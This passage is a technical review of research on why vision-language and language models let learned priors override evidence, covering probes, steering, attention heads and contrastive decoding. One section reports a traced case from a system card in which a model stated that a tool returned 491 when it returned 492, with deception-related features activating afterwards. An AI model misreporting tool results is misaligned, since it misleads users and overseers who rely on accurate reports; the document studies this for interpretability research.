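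Researchers could use the same kind of probe to study the five-legged dog. They could train it to count legs on invented creatures, which have no usual number, and then apply it to five-legged dogs whose legs a model miscounts. If the probe's output were five, at least some of the evidence would have survived. If it were four, the model might have lost the leg early on, or the probe might not carry over from invented animals to dogs.

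### Why a probe's success proves so little about use

The photo's pixels already contain the banana's colour, and a good classifier could read it from them before the model processed them. A successful probe shows only that the information has survived to a given layer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes probes as tests of what hidden states represent, whether or not the model uses it.

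A probe may also compute part of the answer it appears to read from the model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the correct result of a calculation when the model's output was wrong. The model may have worked out the result and failed to write it, or the probe may have learned to do the arithmetic from the input numbers, which the hidden states also contain. The paper favours an explanation in between, in which the states hold partial, noisy information about the result and the probe cleans it up.

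A counting probe could similarly read where the objects are and add them up itself. El-Shangiti and colleagues found that some simple probes did about as well as a more complex one. Simple probes can do less computation of their own, so this result makes it less likely that the probes were doing the counting.

A model may represent the evidence clearly and still be unable to use it. Suppose the image tokens encode "blue", but the attention heads that produce the answer take information only from the question tokens. A probe on the image tokens would recover the colour perfectly, yet "blue" would never compete with "yellow". The evidence is neither lost nor overruled, because it is present in the model but has no route to the answer. Strengthening it in the image tokens would therefore not change the answer.

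### Directions that describe the error and edits that fix it

If researchers can find the direction in which a misleading expectation moves the hidden states, they could try to reverse the movement. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions that best describe the movement also give the best control over the answer. They showed four VLMs a screenshot and asked which of four regions contained a certain item. They also added a sentence that named a wrong region as the item's earlier location. As with the altered page labels, the competing answer came from the input rather than from stored knowledge, but the question about control is the same.

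For 500 screenshots per model, the researchers subtracted the hidden state under an irrelevant sentence from the one under the misleading sentence. They summarised the differences with 32 directions, less than 1% of the 4,096 dimensions in a hidden state. On new screenshots, these directions captured 50% to 64% of the squared length of the differences. The researchers also fitted a set of directions to shuffled pairs, where each subtraction mixed two different screenshots. This set captured less, 38% to 51%.

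The shuffled directions corrected errors about as well as the properly matched ones, though. The researchers took 66 cases in which the misleading sentence had changed the model's answer from the right one to the wrong one named in the sentence, and removed a quarter of the movement along 16 directions of each kind. The matched directions restored 60 answers and the shuffled ones 59, while random edits of the same size restored 7. The shuffled edits worked mainly because they still pointed largely along the matched directions. The part at right angles to those directions restored only 20 answers, even when scaled up to the same size.

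How well a set of directions describes an error is therefore a poor guide to how well it corrects the error. The high success rate also depended on information that a working system would not have. Gong and colleagues computed each edit using the hidden state from a run on the same screenshot without the misleading sentence, in which the model answered correctly. The steering vectors for recoloured objects used only an average over other pictures, which may be one reason they achieved much less.

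### Asking the model what it sees

Researchers can also look for the point of failure without access to the model's hidden states, by asking it simpler questions. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had VLMs fill in a blank in a caption. One picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text alone suggests "volleyball".

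The researchers divided the task into four stages: identifying the evidence, identifying the relationships, rejecting the misleading cue and making the final choice. They tested the first three with yes/no questions. Among cases in which the model guessed wrong from the text alone, they then compared those where it kept its guess after receiving the picture (biased cases) with those where it corrected the guess. The table gives averages for four models.

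| Stage | Example question | Correct reply | Accuracy in biased cases | Accuracy in corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the evidence | Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes | 82% | 92% |
| Identify the relationships | Are the women playing soccer? | Yes | 84% | 94% |
| Reject the misleading cue | Are the women playing volleyball? | No | 24% | 58% |

The biased and corrected cases differ most at the third stage. The models' tendency to answer "yes" probably explains part of the low accuracy there, but not why the biased cases did so much worse. However, the two groups contain different pictures, and those in the biased group may be more confusing.

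These results suggest that when models give a biased answer, they have usually made a mistake before the final choice. In each of the four models, at least 70% of biased cases included a wrong reply about the misleading cue. When models answered all the questions for the first three stages correctly, they filled in the blank correctly 90% to 98% of the time. Some errors occurred only at the final choice, but these were uncommon in this test.

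These errors were slightly more common when the text strongly favoured the wrong word. Fang and colleagues measured the strength of the prior as the probability of the model's text-only guess divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. When this share was 99% or higher, final accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower than in the other cases. They also reworded captions to weaken the prior, for example by changing a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to" a girl to one she is "holding in front of" her. This could change the model's final word while its replies about the picture stayed the same. The researchers built these examples to show that the effect exists, so they don't measure how often it occurs.

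However, replies to questions measure perception imperfectly. The prior can influence them too, because volleyball on a beach is just as typical when the question mentions it. Each question is also a separate run with different text, so a correct reply shows that the model can find the detail when a question names it, but not that it registered the detail while filling in the blank.

### Conflicts with passages and tool results

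In text, the equivalent question is whether a model that answers "Germany" from memory still encodes "Taiwan" from the altered passage. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They recorded how models such as Llama 3 8B answered without a passage, then supplied passages that supported or contradicted those answers. Their data included the altered passages from Longpre and colleagues.

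One probe read the hidden state just before the answer and distinguished contradicting passages from supporting ones with about 90% accuracy. In Llama 3 8B, it did no better than chance in the early layers and was most accurate at layer 14. Another probe, which predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict before it settles on a source. The two probes peaked only two layers apart, which is weak evidence for that order. The conflict probe may also have detected awkward wording in the swapped passages.

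More importantly, these probes detect whether there is a conflict and which source the model will follow, not the passage's answer. A hidden state could encode that something in the passage doesn't fit without encoding "Taiwan". To test whether it encodes the answer, researchers could swap in names from a fixed list of countries and train a probe to read the substituted name. They could then compare the probe's accuracy when the model follows the passage with its accuracy when the model answers from memory. This would parallel the comparison between successes and failures on recoloured objects.

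Other work on text suggests that generalising from one set of conflicts is risky. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding that attention heads favouring the passage and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) extends the study of such conflicts to code generation, which is closer to the work agents do.

For tool outputs, the most direct evidence is a single case in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. In the company's tests, the model sometimes misreported a tool's result when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model said the tool had returned 491.

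Anthropic traced the answer with an attribution graph, a map of how features inside the model contribute to its output. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have linked to a concept, such as a number that ends in 92. The graph showed two competing routes to an answer. One led from the tool's result and favoured 492, while the other led from the problem and favoured 491, which the model had worked out while reading it, before calling the tool. The second route had more influence on the output, so the model answered 491.

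In this case, the evidence reached the model, but the model reported the answer it would have given without it. That makes this the clearest example of failed arbitration in a tool report, although the prior came from a calculation earlier in the run rather than a stored fact. One traced episode can't show how often agents misreport results for this reason, and the graph does not test what the model would have reported if the tool had returned a very different number.

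The model also appeared to detect the mismatch afterwards. Features related to deception and mistakes became active only after it wrote 491. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies questioning whether the output was really 491. Anthropic concluded that the model did not intend to deceive when it gave the wrong number, but that it then represented its own report as misleading.

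## What attention shows about the choice between prior and evidence

In Anthropic's trace, two routes through the model competed to determine the answer. Attention heads carry information from the evidence to the answer, so they are an obvious place to look for such routes.

Researchers have used attention to argue that models attend too little to the evidence, that particular heads carry the prior or the evidence, and that changing attention changes the answer. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a model might attend closely to a blue banana and still answer "yellow" because another head supplies the usual colour.

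### Why a high attention weight does not show influence

An attention head's weights come from applying softmax to a set of scores, so they add up to 1. The head multiplies a vector from each earlier position by its weight and adds up the results. The direct effect of one position on the choice between "blue" and "yellow" is therefore a product:

effect = attention weight × push

A position's push is how much its vector would raise the logit of "blue" relative to "yellow" if that position had all the attention weight. Its effect is its weight multiplied by its push. Suppose a patch of background has a weight of 0.60 and a push of 0.1, while a patch of banana has a weight of 0.05 and a push of 8. Their effects are 0.06 and 0.40, so the banana patch has almost seven times the effect with a twelfth of the weight.

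An attention head can also lower the logit of the token it attends to. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models a false statement, for example that Google developed the iPhone, and then had them complete the same sentence. Some of the heads that attended to "Google" raised its logit, while others lowered it, which favored the true answer, "Apple". Someone who looked only at the attention weights would have counted both kinds of head as signs that the model was following the false statement.

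A low weight on the image can be just as misleading. The word "banana" in the question may have picked up the colour from the image in an earlier layer, and the last position can then get "blue" from that word without attending to the image. The weights must also add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to gather must still assign its weight somewhere.

### Attention to the image in longer answers

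Several early remedies for object hallucination were based on the idea that models attend too little to the image. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024) noticed that objects missing from the image often appeared in a caption after attention had concentrated on a few earlier tokens, such as punctuation marks. They suggested that the model was using these tokens as a summary and attending too little to the image. Their method lowers the score of continuations that show this pattern, and goes back to choose another word if the pattern persists.

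*Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) reports that when a model named an object that wasn't in the picture, it would sometimes continue the caption with the same object after the picture was removed. This is better evidence of a prior than any attention weight, because the model gives the same wrong answer without the image. The paper's method, PAI, raises the attention scores of all image tokens and subtracts the logits of a run without the image. The subtraction could reduce such errors by itself, so the method's success doesn't show how much attention matters.

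If the image loses influence as a caption grows, errors should become more likely towards the end. *First Logit Boosting* (Ha, Baek and So, 2026) tracked the probabilities of object words at each position in detailed captions. As the captions went on, the average probability fell for objects in the picture and rose for absent ones.

They attribute this trend to distance. Most VLMs encode token positions in a way that tends to weaken attention between distant tokens, and every new word of a caption is further from the image. But they measured word probabilities, not attention, and the trend could also plausibly arise because captions tend to name the most obvious objects first, leaving fewer real objects to name later. The distances also slightly weaken their explanation. LLaVA-1.5, one of the two older models they tested, turns a picture into 576 tokens, while its captions averaged 105. Even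 for the first word of a caption, the top of the picture is more than 500 positions further away than the bottom, so the length of the caption adds comparatively little.

Their remedy saves the logits from the first step, when the model has written nothing yet, and adds them to the logits at every later step *t*:

new logits = logits at step *t* + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.05*t*)) × first logits

The weight on the first logits grows from 0.12 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50. At the first step, words for objects in the picture generally score higher than words for absent objects, so adding the first logits later should favour the objects in the picture. The share of captions with at least one absent object fell from 48.9% to 31.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 51.7% to 43.8% for InstructBLIP.

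However, object words accounted for less than half of the gain. The most probable first token is "The", so the method also makes "The" more likely later in the caption. When Ha and colleagues boosted only "The" in LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 48.8% to 29.9%, slightly lower than with the full method (30.7%). Boosting only nouns reduced it to 41.1%.

The likely reason is that "the" often refers back to something the caption has already mentioned, while "a" introduces something new. Among the nouns that the researchers could classify as real or absent, 6% of those after "the" were absent from the image, compared with 23% of those after "a". The probability of absent objects also rose much less along the caption in sentences that began with "The". Those sentences are just as far from the image as others at the same point, so distance can't be the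 whole explanation. The prior has the most influence when a model has run out of obvious objects and starts a sentence with "A", because it then has to name something.

A model might also give the image enough attention overall but too little to the part that matters. *See Fair, Speak Truth* (Azeez, Deria and colleagues, 2026) shows a photo of a motorcyclist and a girl with a bicycle. LLaVA-1.5 concentrated its attention on the motorcycle and left the girl out of its caption. The researchers reduced attention to dominant objects and increased it for rare ones that the model had detected with confidence. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 48.0% to 39.7%. FarSight, an earlier method used for comparison, lowered it to 41.6%, so balancing attention between objects may account for only a small part of the improvement.

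### Boosting attention to the parts being counted

Captions are a poor way to test whether attention to the evidence matters, because researchers can point a model to an extra ear on a rabbit but not to an absent fork. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani and colleagues drew boxes around the altered parts of their pictures and changed how much attention the models gave to the areas inside and outside them.

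To multiply the attention on some tokens by a factor α relative to the rest, they added log α to those tokens' scores before softmax. If the ears receive 10% of a head's attention and α is 2, their share becomes 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. A second factor, β, does the same for the background. At β = 0, the model can't attend to the background.

An earlier version of the study, with 168 pairs of pictures, tried 445 combinations of strength, region and layers on six open models. The best combination for each model raised accuracy on altered pictures by 2.8 to 8.3 points when the models had to complete a sentence with the count. Qwen3-VL-32B gained the most, rising from 48.6% to 56.9%. It gave the typical count 5.4 points less often, so roughly a third of its improvement came from fewer errors of other kinds.

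These gains are probably too high, because the researchers used the same pictures to choose the best of 445 combinations and to measure the gain. A few pictures can also change the averages a lot, because the ten categories count equally, although some have 27 pictures and one has five. For Gemma3-12B, three more correct answers about sea creatures account for 6 of the 7.4 points gained. The current version of the study has 554 pairs and only 12 settings per model to choose from. In its multiple-choice test, the gain averages 3.3 points and ranges from 0.9 to 5.8.

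Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gains. For Qwen3-VL-32B, changing the last third of the layers produced the 8.3-point gain, while the best result from changing the first third was a 3.2-point loss. That loss would be odd if trying enough combinations always produced a gain. But the best layers to change differed between models, and the pattern was reversed for Gemma3-27B.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary pictures. Accuracy rose there too, by up to 6.4 points, so the method does not simply make models answer with unusual numbers. But the typical count is correct on an ordinary picture, so weakening the prior could not raise accuracy there. The extra attention must have improved counting in some other way, and it may have done the same on the altered pictures. The researchers also replaced the object's name in the question with a more general one, such as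 "bird" instead of "parrot". Accuracy changed by less than 3 points in both models tested, so the specific name did not trigger most of the typical counts.

The study does not report what happens when the same attention boost goes to a box of equal size elsewhere in the picture. If accuracy rose just as much, the location of the boost would not matter. Several of the best settings also blocked out everything outside the box, which is close to cropping the picture, and Vo and colleagues had already found that removing the background helps.

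Even so, this is causal evidence, because changing the attention changed some answers while the picture and the question stayed the same. Attention maps alone can't provide such evidence, and they are ambiguous here. The counted parts received more attention when the models answered correctly, but in some failures Qwen3-VL-8B attended mainly to the right region and still gave the wrong count. These failures fit better with the model encoding the evidence but not using it.

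When a person marked exactly where to look, the best model in the earlier version still got 43% of the altered pictures wrong. Too little attention to the evidence seems to be a real but small part of the problem with counting.

### Heads that supply the usual colour

Lietzow and colleagues used their "here" and "usually" questions about recoloured objects to look for the attention heads that bring the prior into the answer. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

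The models were right 86% to 96% of the time when the picture did not conflict with the right answer, as in "here" questions about any picture and "usually" questions about pictures with normal colours. When asked for the usual colour of a strawberry shown in blue, they were right only 18% to 56% of the time, and most of their wrong answers were "blue". Larger models did better within the same family, but LLaVA-NeXT scored much lower than Qwen-VL at the same size.

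To find the heads responsible, the researchers swapped the output of one head at a time between the "here" run and the "usually" run on the same picture. Swapping most heads made almost no difference. The few exceptions were either promoting heads, which moved the answer towards that of the run they came from, or suppressing heads, which moved it the other way. These two types made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads and were mostly in the second half of the network.

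A swap shows that a head can change the answer, but not that the head is necessary. To test whether the promoting heads were necessary, the researchers set the output of all of them to zero at the last position and counted how many answers changed.

| Model | Accuracy on "usually" with an altered picture | Promoting heads | "Usually" answers changed by removal | "Here" answers changed by removal |
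|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 17.7% | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 55.7% | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, a model that had correctly answered "red" usually switched to "blue", while answers about the colour in the picture hardly changed. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these VLMs report what they see by default and need a small set of heads to bring in stored knowledge. Removing the suppressing heads changed at most 19.2% of the "usually" answers. This result is a rough control for the damage caused by removing any heads, though there were fewer suppressing heads to remove.

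In some models, the effect is spread over many heads. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were removed stayed the same when only one was removed, whichever one it was. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, removing a single head changed 58.7% of answers. The feed-forward blocks, which researchers often regard as the main store of facts, mattered less than the heads in every model. Even so, removing the relevant blocks in Qwen-VL 3B changed 74% of the "usually" answers.

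The heads also seem to serve two different functions. A few late heads write the colour directly into the output. In more than 80% of cases, the logit lens showed the pictured colour among the top 20 tokens in the difference between such a head's outputs in the two runs. For most of the earlier heads, it showed no colour, even though removing them had strong effects. These heads apparently control which information reaches the later ones.

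In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, this control is visible in the attention weights. The share of attention on the image was 19 to 24 percentage points higher for "here" questions than for "usually" questions. In PaliGemma, the heads attended heavily to the image for both questions, with almost no difference on average. Yet removing these heads changed more answers in PaliGemma than in the other models. A study of attention weights alone would therefore have missed the mechanism in PaliGemma.

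The heads are not specific to colour. A second search, using 42 pictures that violate common sense in other ways, such as an object in an impossible environment, found most of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the heads from this search changed 38% to 59% of "usually" answers and 4% to 14% of "here" answers. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference between the two kinds of answer was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

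The evidence that seeing is the default is weaker than the table suggests. Lietzow and colleagues found these heads by changing the question, which favours heads that respond to the word "usually". As a check, they also searched by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture from the normal to the altered version. Removing the promoting heads found this way changed up to 40.6% of "here" answers. In both Qwen-VL models and LLaVA-NeXT, it changed more "here" answers than "usually" answers, which reverses the asymmetry. So at least some VLMs also have heads that matter mainly for reporting the visible colour. Lietzow and colleagues rightly point out that 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in the main test, but if seeing were a default that needed no particular heads, removing these heads should have changed far fewer answers.

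More importantly, this experiment starts from questions for which the prior is the right answer, so it shows how stored knowledge enters an answer when the user asks for it, and not why models also use it when the user asks about the picture. The same heads could be responsible, active at the wrong time, but one result suggests that more is involved. Putting a single head's output from a "here" run into a "usually" run changed between 27% and 74% of answers, while the reverse swap changed at most 2.6%. Making one of these heads behave as it would for the "usually" question is therefore rarely enough to make a model that is shown a blue strawberry call it red.

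A direct test would use the pictures the researchers left out, for which a model wrongly answers a "here" question with the usual colour. If removing the promoting heads changed these answers to the visible colour, the same heads would be responsible for the intrusion. A model that is right 86% of the time would get about 65 of the 467 pictures wrong. That might be enough for the test, though not all of those errors would be the usual colour.

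### Memory heads and context heads in text

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) had already identified two kinds of attention heads in language models that are given a statement contradicting what they have learned. If a passage says that the capital of France is Rome, memory heads bring in "Paris" from stored knowledge, and context heads bring in "Rome" from the passage. Both kinds matter most in the later layers, where the two answers compete. Removing memory heads made models follow the passage more often, and removing context heads made them answer from memory more often.

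The results from text models are more balanced than those from VLMs, since each answer depends on its own set of heads. The search method may partly explain the difference. When Lietzow and colleagues searched by changing the picture instead of the question, they also found heads that the visible answer depended on, and three of their five models then looked more like the text models.

The iPhone experiment by Ortu and colleagues suggests that the labels can mislead. The heads that favoured "Apple" did so largely by suppressing "Google" rather than by supplying the fact. A removal test would classify such a head as a memory head, because the model outputs "Google" more often without it. But the head acts on the evidence, and it might suppress a true statement just as readily.

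*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that a single influential attention head can contribute to both the answer from memory and the answer from the context, so removing it to weaken one also weakens the other. Their method, JuICE, instead runs the model twice, saving the outputs of selected heads in the first run and using them to steer the second.

PaliGemma 3B may show the same thing in a VLM. Removing the heads found by the picture-based search changed 17.4% of its "here" answers and 35.7% of its "usually" answers. Either that group contains heads of both kinds, or some of the heads affect both answers. Removing the heads one at a time would help determine which explanation is right.

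When attention heads have mixed roles, it is harder to attribute an error to a particular head. If the same head carries "Paris" in one prompt and "Rome" in another, a list of memory heads only describes how a model behaved on one set of prompts, and an engineer could not make the model faithful by switching those heads off.

### Whether images, documents and tools share these heads

The errors about the banana, the summary and the test report would be more closely related if the same attention heads brought in the prior each time. None of these studies tested that. The text studies used language models without images, whereas Lietzow and colleagues used pictures. The studies also used different models, whose heads can't be matched by number. For tool results, the closest evidence is still Anthropic's single trace, which followed features rather than individual heads.

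Studies of VLMs give reasons to expect either shared or separate mechanisms for images and text. Lietzow and colleagues cite one study that found attention heads that were important whether researchers corrupted the text or the image, and another that examined where the circuits for the two kinds of input diverge. VLMs could have both kinds of mechanism if they retrieve stored knowledge in the same way for every input but read the evidence through separate routes. For example, the stored fact that strawberries are red is the same whether the conflicting colour comes from a photo or a sentence, but image tokens and words reach the model in quite different forms.

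One VLM would be enough to test this. Researchers could give it the same conflict in three forms: a photo of a blue strawberry, a passage that describes one, and the output of a colour-measuring tool that returns "blue". They would use the photos to find the promoting heads, remove those heads, and see whether the answers to "usually" questions changed as often with the passage and the tool output as with the photos. They should also check that these heads don't just copy words from the prompt, as some heads do with a user's false count.

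The more useful version would again start from errors, in which the model is asked about a particular strawberry and answers "red" although the photo, passage or tool output gives its colour as blue. Such errors may be rare for colour, so counts might work better. The photo could show a five-legged dog, the passage could describe one, and the tool could return a leg count of five. If removing one set of heads corrected the answers in all three settings, that would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism. If it corrected only the answers about photos, the model would be producing similar errors by different mechanisms.

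## Contrastive decoding as a way to subtract the prior

Contrastive decoding changes a model's output logits and leaves its internal states alone, whereas changing the model's attention affects how it gathers evidence. It runs the model a second time with the evidence removed or damaged, then subtracts the logits of that run from the normal ones. The second run estimates the prior, so the subtraction should leave mostly what the evidence contributed.

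Contrastive decoding can raise a model's score in ways unrelated to the prior, and in tests with images these explain much of its success. So when subtracting the prior corrects an error, the prior may not have caused it.

### The rule and a worked example

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, derive the rule from probabilities. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 10% without the photo and 40% with it. The photo has made "blue" four times as probable. The method multiplies each token's normal probability by this ratio, raised to a power α that sets the strength of the correction:

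new probability ∝ P(with evidence) × (P(with evidence) ÷ P(without evidence))^α

The logarithm of a probability is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. Softmax ignores such constants, so taking logarithms gives a rule for logits:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit with evidence − α × logit with weakened evidence

At α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. The table works through the blue banana at α = 1.

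| | Blue | Yellow | Chance of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the photo | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Without the photo | 0.0 | 2.2 | 10% |
| After the subtraction | 4.0 | 2.6 | 80% |

The model now answers "blue". But suppose the weakened run uses a noisy photo that blurs the banana's shape but leaves its colour visible. The model no longer recognises a banana, so its prior for yellow is weaker, and the logits from the weakened run might be 1.8 for "blue" and 1.6 for "yellow". The new logits are then 2.2 for "blue" and 3.2 for "yellow", and the chance of "blue" falls to 27%.

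In the first case, weakening the evidence lowers the logit for "blue" by 2.0 and the logit for "yellow" by only 0.2. In the second, it lowers "blue" by 0.2 and "yellow" by 0.8. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, the true answer's lead over a false one changes by α times the difference between the two drops, so the method helps only when weakening the evidence lowers the true answer's logit more than the false one's.

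If the weakened run carries no information and gives both colours the same score, the subtraction doubles the gap between them. Yellow's lead grows from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of "blue" falls from 40% to 31%. A temperature of 0.5 would have exactly the same effect. The order of the answers doesn't change, but a model that samples will pick the top answer more often.

The subtraction can also promote implausible tokens. If "plaid" has a logit of −5 with the photo and −15 without it, its new logit is 5, which is higher than that of "blue". Most versions for images therefore add a plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose probability in the normal run is less than a fraction β of the top token's. Researchers usually set β to 0.1. In the example, this removes "plaid" and keeps "blue", because a token needs a normal logit of at least 0.1.

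The constraint also limits which errors the method can correct. With the usual setting, contrastive decoding can correct an error only if the model gave the right answer at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely answer. If a model answers "four" in 95 of 100 samples for a five-legged dog, "five" has at most a 5% chance. That is below the 9.5% cutoff, so the constraint discards "five" before the subtraction.

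### Context-aware decoding for passages and summaries

Shi and colleagues call their method context-aware decoding. In their example, a passage lists Argentina's three World Cup wins, the last in 2022, but the model LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many the country has won. The weakened run contains the question without the passage.

They tested it on the altered passages from Longpre and colleagues, in which another name replaces the answer. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the substitute name 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the subtraction. They also asked models to complete proverbs with an unusual word, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". Here the instruction served as the evidence, and LLaMA's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%.

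Subtracting the prior raised LLaMA's score on summaries of XSum articles from 47.7 to 66.4 on FactKB, an automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its source. One article reports the death of an Irish actor called Lally. The ordinary summary added the first name Pat and an age of 82, neither of which the article mentions. With the subtraction, the model identified him by two television series that the article mentions.

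Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the summary experiments with eight models and added two datasets in which the summary has to answer a question. FactKB scores rose in 26 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, but on the two added datasets the summaries shared fewer words on average with the human-written references. The method also took nearly twice as long, at 0.077 seconds per token instead of 0.042, because the model runs twice.

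### Four ways to weaken an image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, applied the idea to images. Later methods mainly change how they weaken the second run:

- Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image but tells the model that it is "a confused objects detector".
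- Self-introspective decoding keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention, for example 100 of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5.
- AvisC keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention, which it treats as uninformative, and sets the others to zero.

Of the last two methods, one keeps the tokens that get the most attention and the other keeps those that get the least, yet papers have reported gains for both. Either at least one method relies on a mistaken assumption about which tokens matter, or the gains don't depend much on which tokens are kept.

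Leng and colleagues reported higher accuracy on POPE, the set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photo. From their figures, we can also calculate how often a model wrongly answers "yes" when the object is absent. Because half of the questions are about absent objects, this share equals 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. The table gives the results for photos from the GQA dataset, with absent objects that often appear alongside the objects in the photo.

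| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Yes" to absent objects before | "Yes" to absent objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.1% | 76.1% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen-VL | 75.5% | 80.0% | 20% | 24% |
| InstructBLIP | 70.6% | 75.1% | 43% | 36% |

Two of the three models became more accurate even though they reported more objects that weren't there, because they also recognised more of the objects that were. The higher accuracy may be useful, but it does not reflect less object hallucination.

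### Hallucinated answers and the text-only run

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence that the prior causes these errors. One of their example pictures shows six dwarfs in front of Snow White. When asked how many dwarfs there are, LLaVA-1.5 answers "seven" with or without the picture, as we would expect if the prior caused the error.

They first asked whether the vision encoder had missed the objects. For POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly, they compared the encoder's representation of the photo with that of the phrase "A photo of a [object]". This test detected with 83% accuracy whether the object was present, so they concluded that the encoder was not the main problem.

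The other figures they report weaken this conclusion. A precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3% imply that about 82% of these questions were about objects that were in the photo but that the model had failed to report, so always answering "present" would have scored about 82%. For the absent objects that the model claimed to see, the encoder test was right only about 15% of the time. A different similarity cut-off might have done better, but this result gives little reason to rule out the encoder as the cause when the model hallucinates an object.

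They also measured how far the model's output probabilities with the image were from those of the text-only run, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for correct ones. Wrong answers were thus closer to the prior, as expected if the prior causes them.

Uncertainty could produce the same pattern. Suppose the text-only run gives "yes" a probability of 40%. A confident, correct "yes" at 95% diverges from that run by 0.70, while a hesitant, wrong "yes" at 55% diverges by 0.05. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so their errors would be closer to any undecided distribution. Comparing right and wrong answers given with equal confidence would show whether the prior contributes anything beyond uncertainty.

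NoLan subtracts the logits the model produces from the text alone. Its stronger version raises the subtraction weight, α, from 0.8 towards 1.6 as the output distributions with and without the image become more similar. On POPE questions about MSCOCO photos, NoLan raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy over a sampling baseline from 83.3% to 87.1% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 79.0% to 83.8% when they were objects that often appear with those in the photo.

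### Higher scores without better perception

Sampling is an odd baseline for a question with two possible answers. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether there is a phone in a photo that doesn't have one. The model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers correctly, while sampling is wrong about one time in eleven. The plausibility constraint removes "yes" because its probability is just under a tenth of that of "no", so sampling with the constraint is always right too, even without the subtraction.

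They therefore tested the constraint alone. On GQA questions where the absent objects were chosen at random, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with sampling from 83.8% to 85.4%, while full visual contrastive decoding reached 86.6%. When the absent objects were ones that typically appear alongside those in the image, the constraint raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full method reached 76.4%. The constraint accounts for a little over half of the full method's gain in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

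NoLan's results look much less impressive when compared with those of greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues report greedy accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 on the MSCOCO photos of 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% in the random, popular and adversarial settings. The stronger version of NoLan scored 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.8%. The two studies may have used slightly different prompts, but a method that removes the cause of most errors should improve accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points.

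Another variant shows how misleading POPE gains can be. *CHASD* (Huang, Zhang and Luo, 2026) applies the subtraction only when the most probable token has a probability below 50%. It reports that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with random absent objects rose from 81.2% to 88.6%, averaged over three datasets. But if a model puts nearly all its probability on "yes" and "no", one of them will almost always have at least 50%, so the subtraction should rarely be applied. The baseline is also suspiciously low. The paper describes it as greedy decoding, yet it is below the 83.5% average that Ren and colleagues report for sampling on the same three datasets.

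Yin and colleagues also compared the methods under greedy decoding, where the constraint makes no difference to ordinary output. On MSCOCO photos with random absent objects, visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and the share of "yes" answers from 39% to 46%, closer to the correct 50%. On GQA photos with typical companions, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54%. The method raised that share to 63% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

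The noisy images explain this push towards "yes". With noise, the model mostly answered "no", presumably because it could no longer make out the objects. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" favours "yes", whether or not the object is present. The theory behind the method predicts that the noisy run would lean towards "yes" for typical objects, such as a chair beside a table, because the model would have only its prior to rely on.

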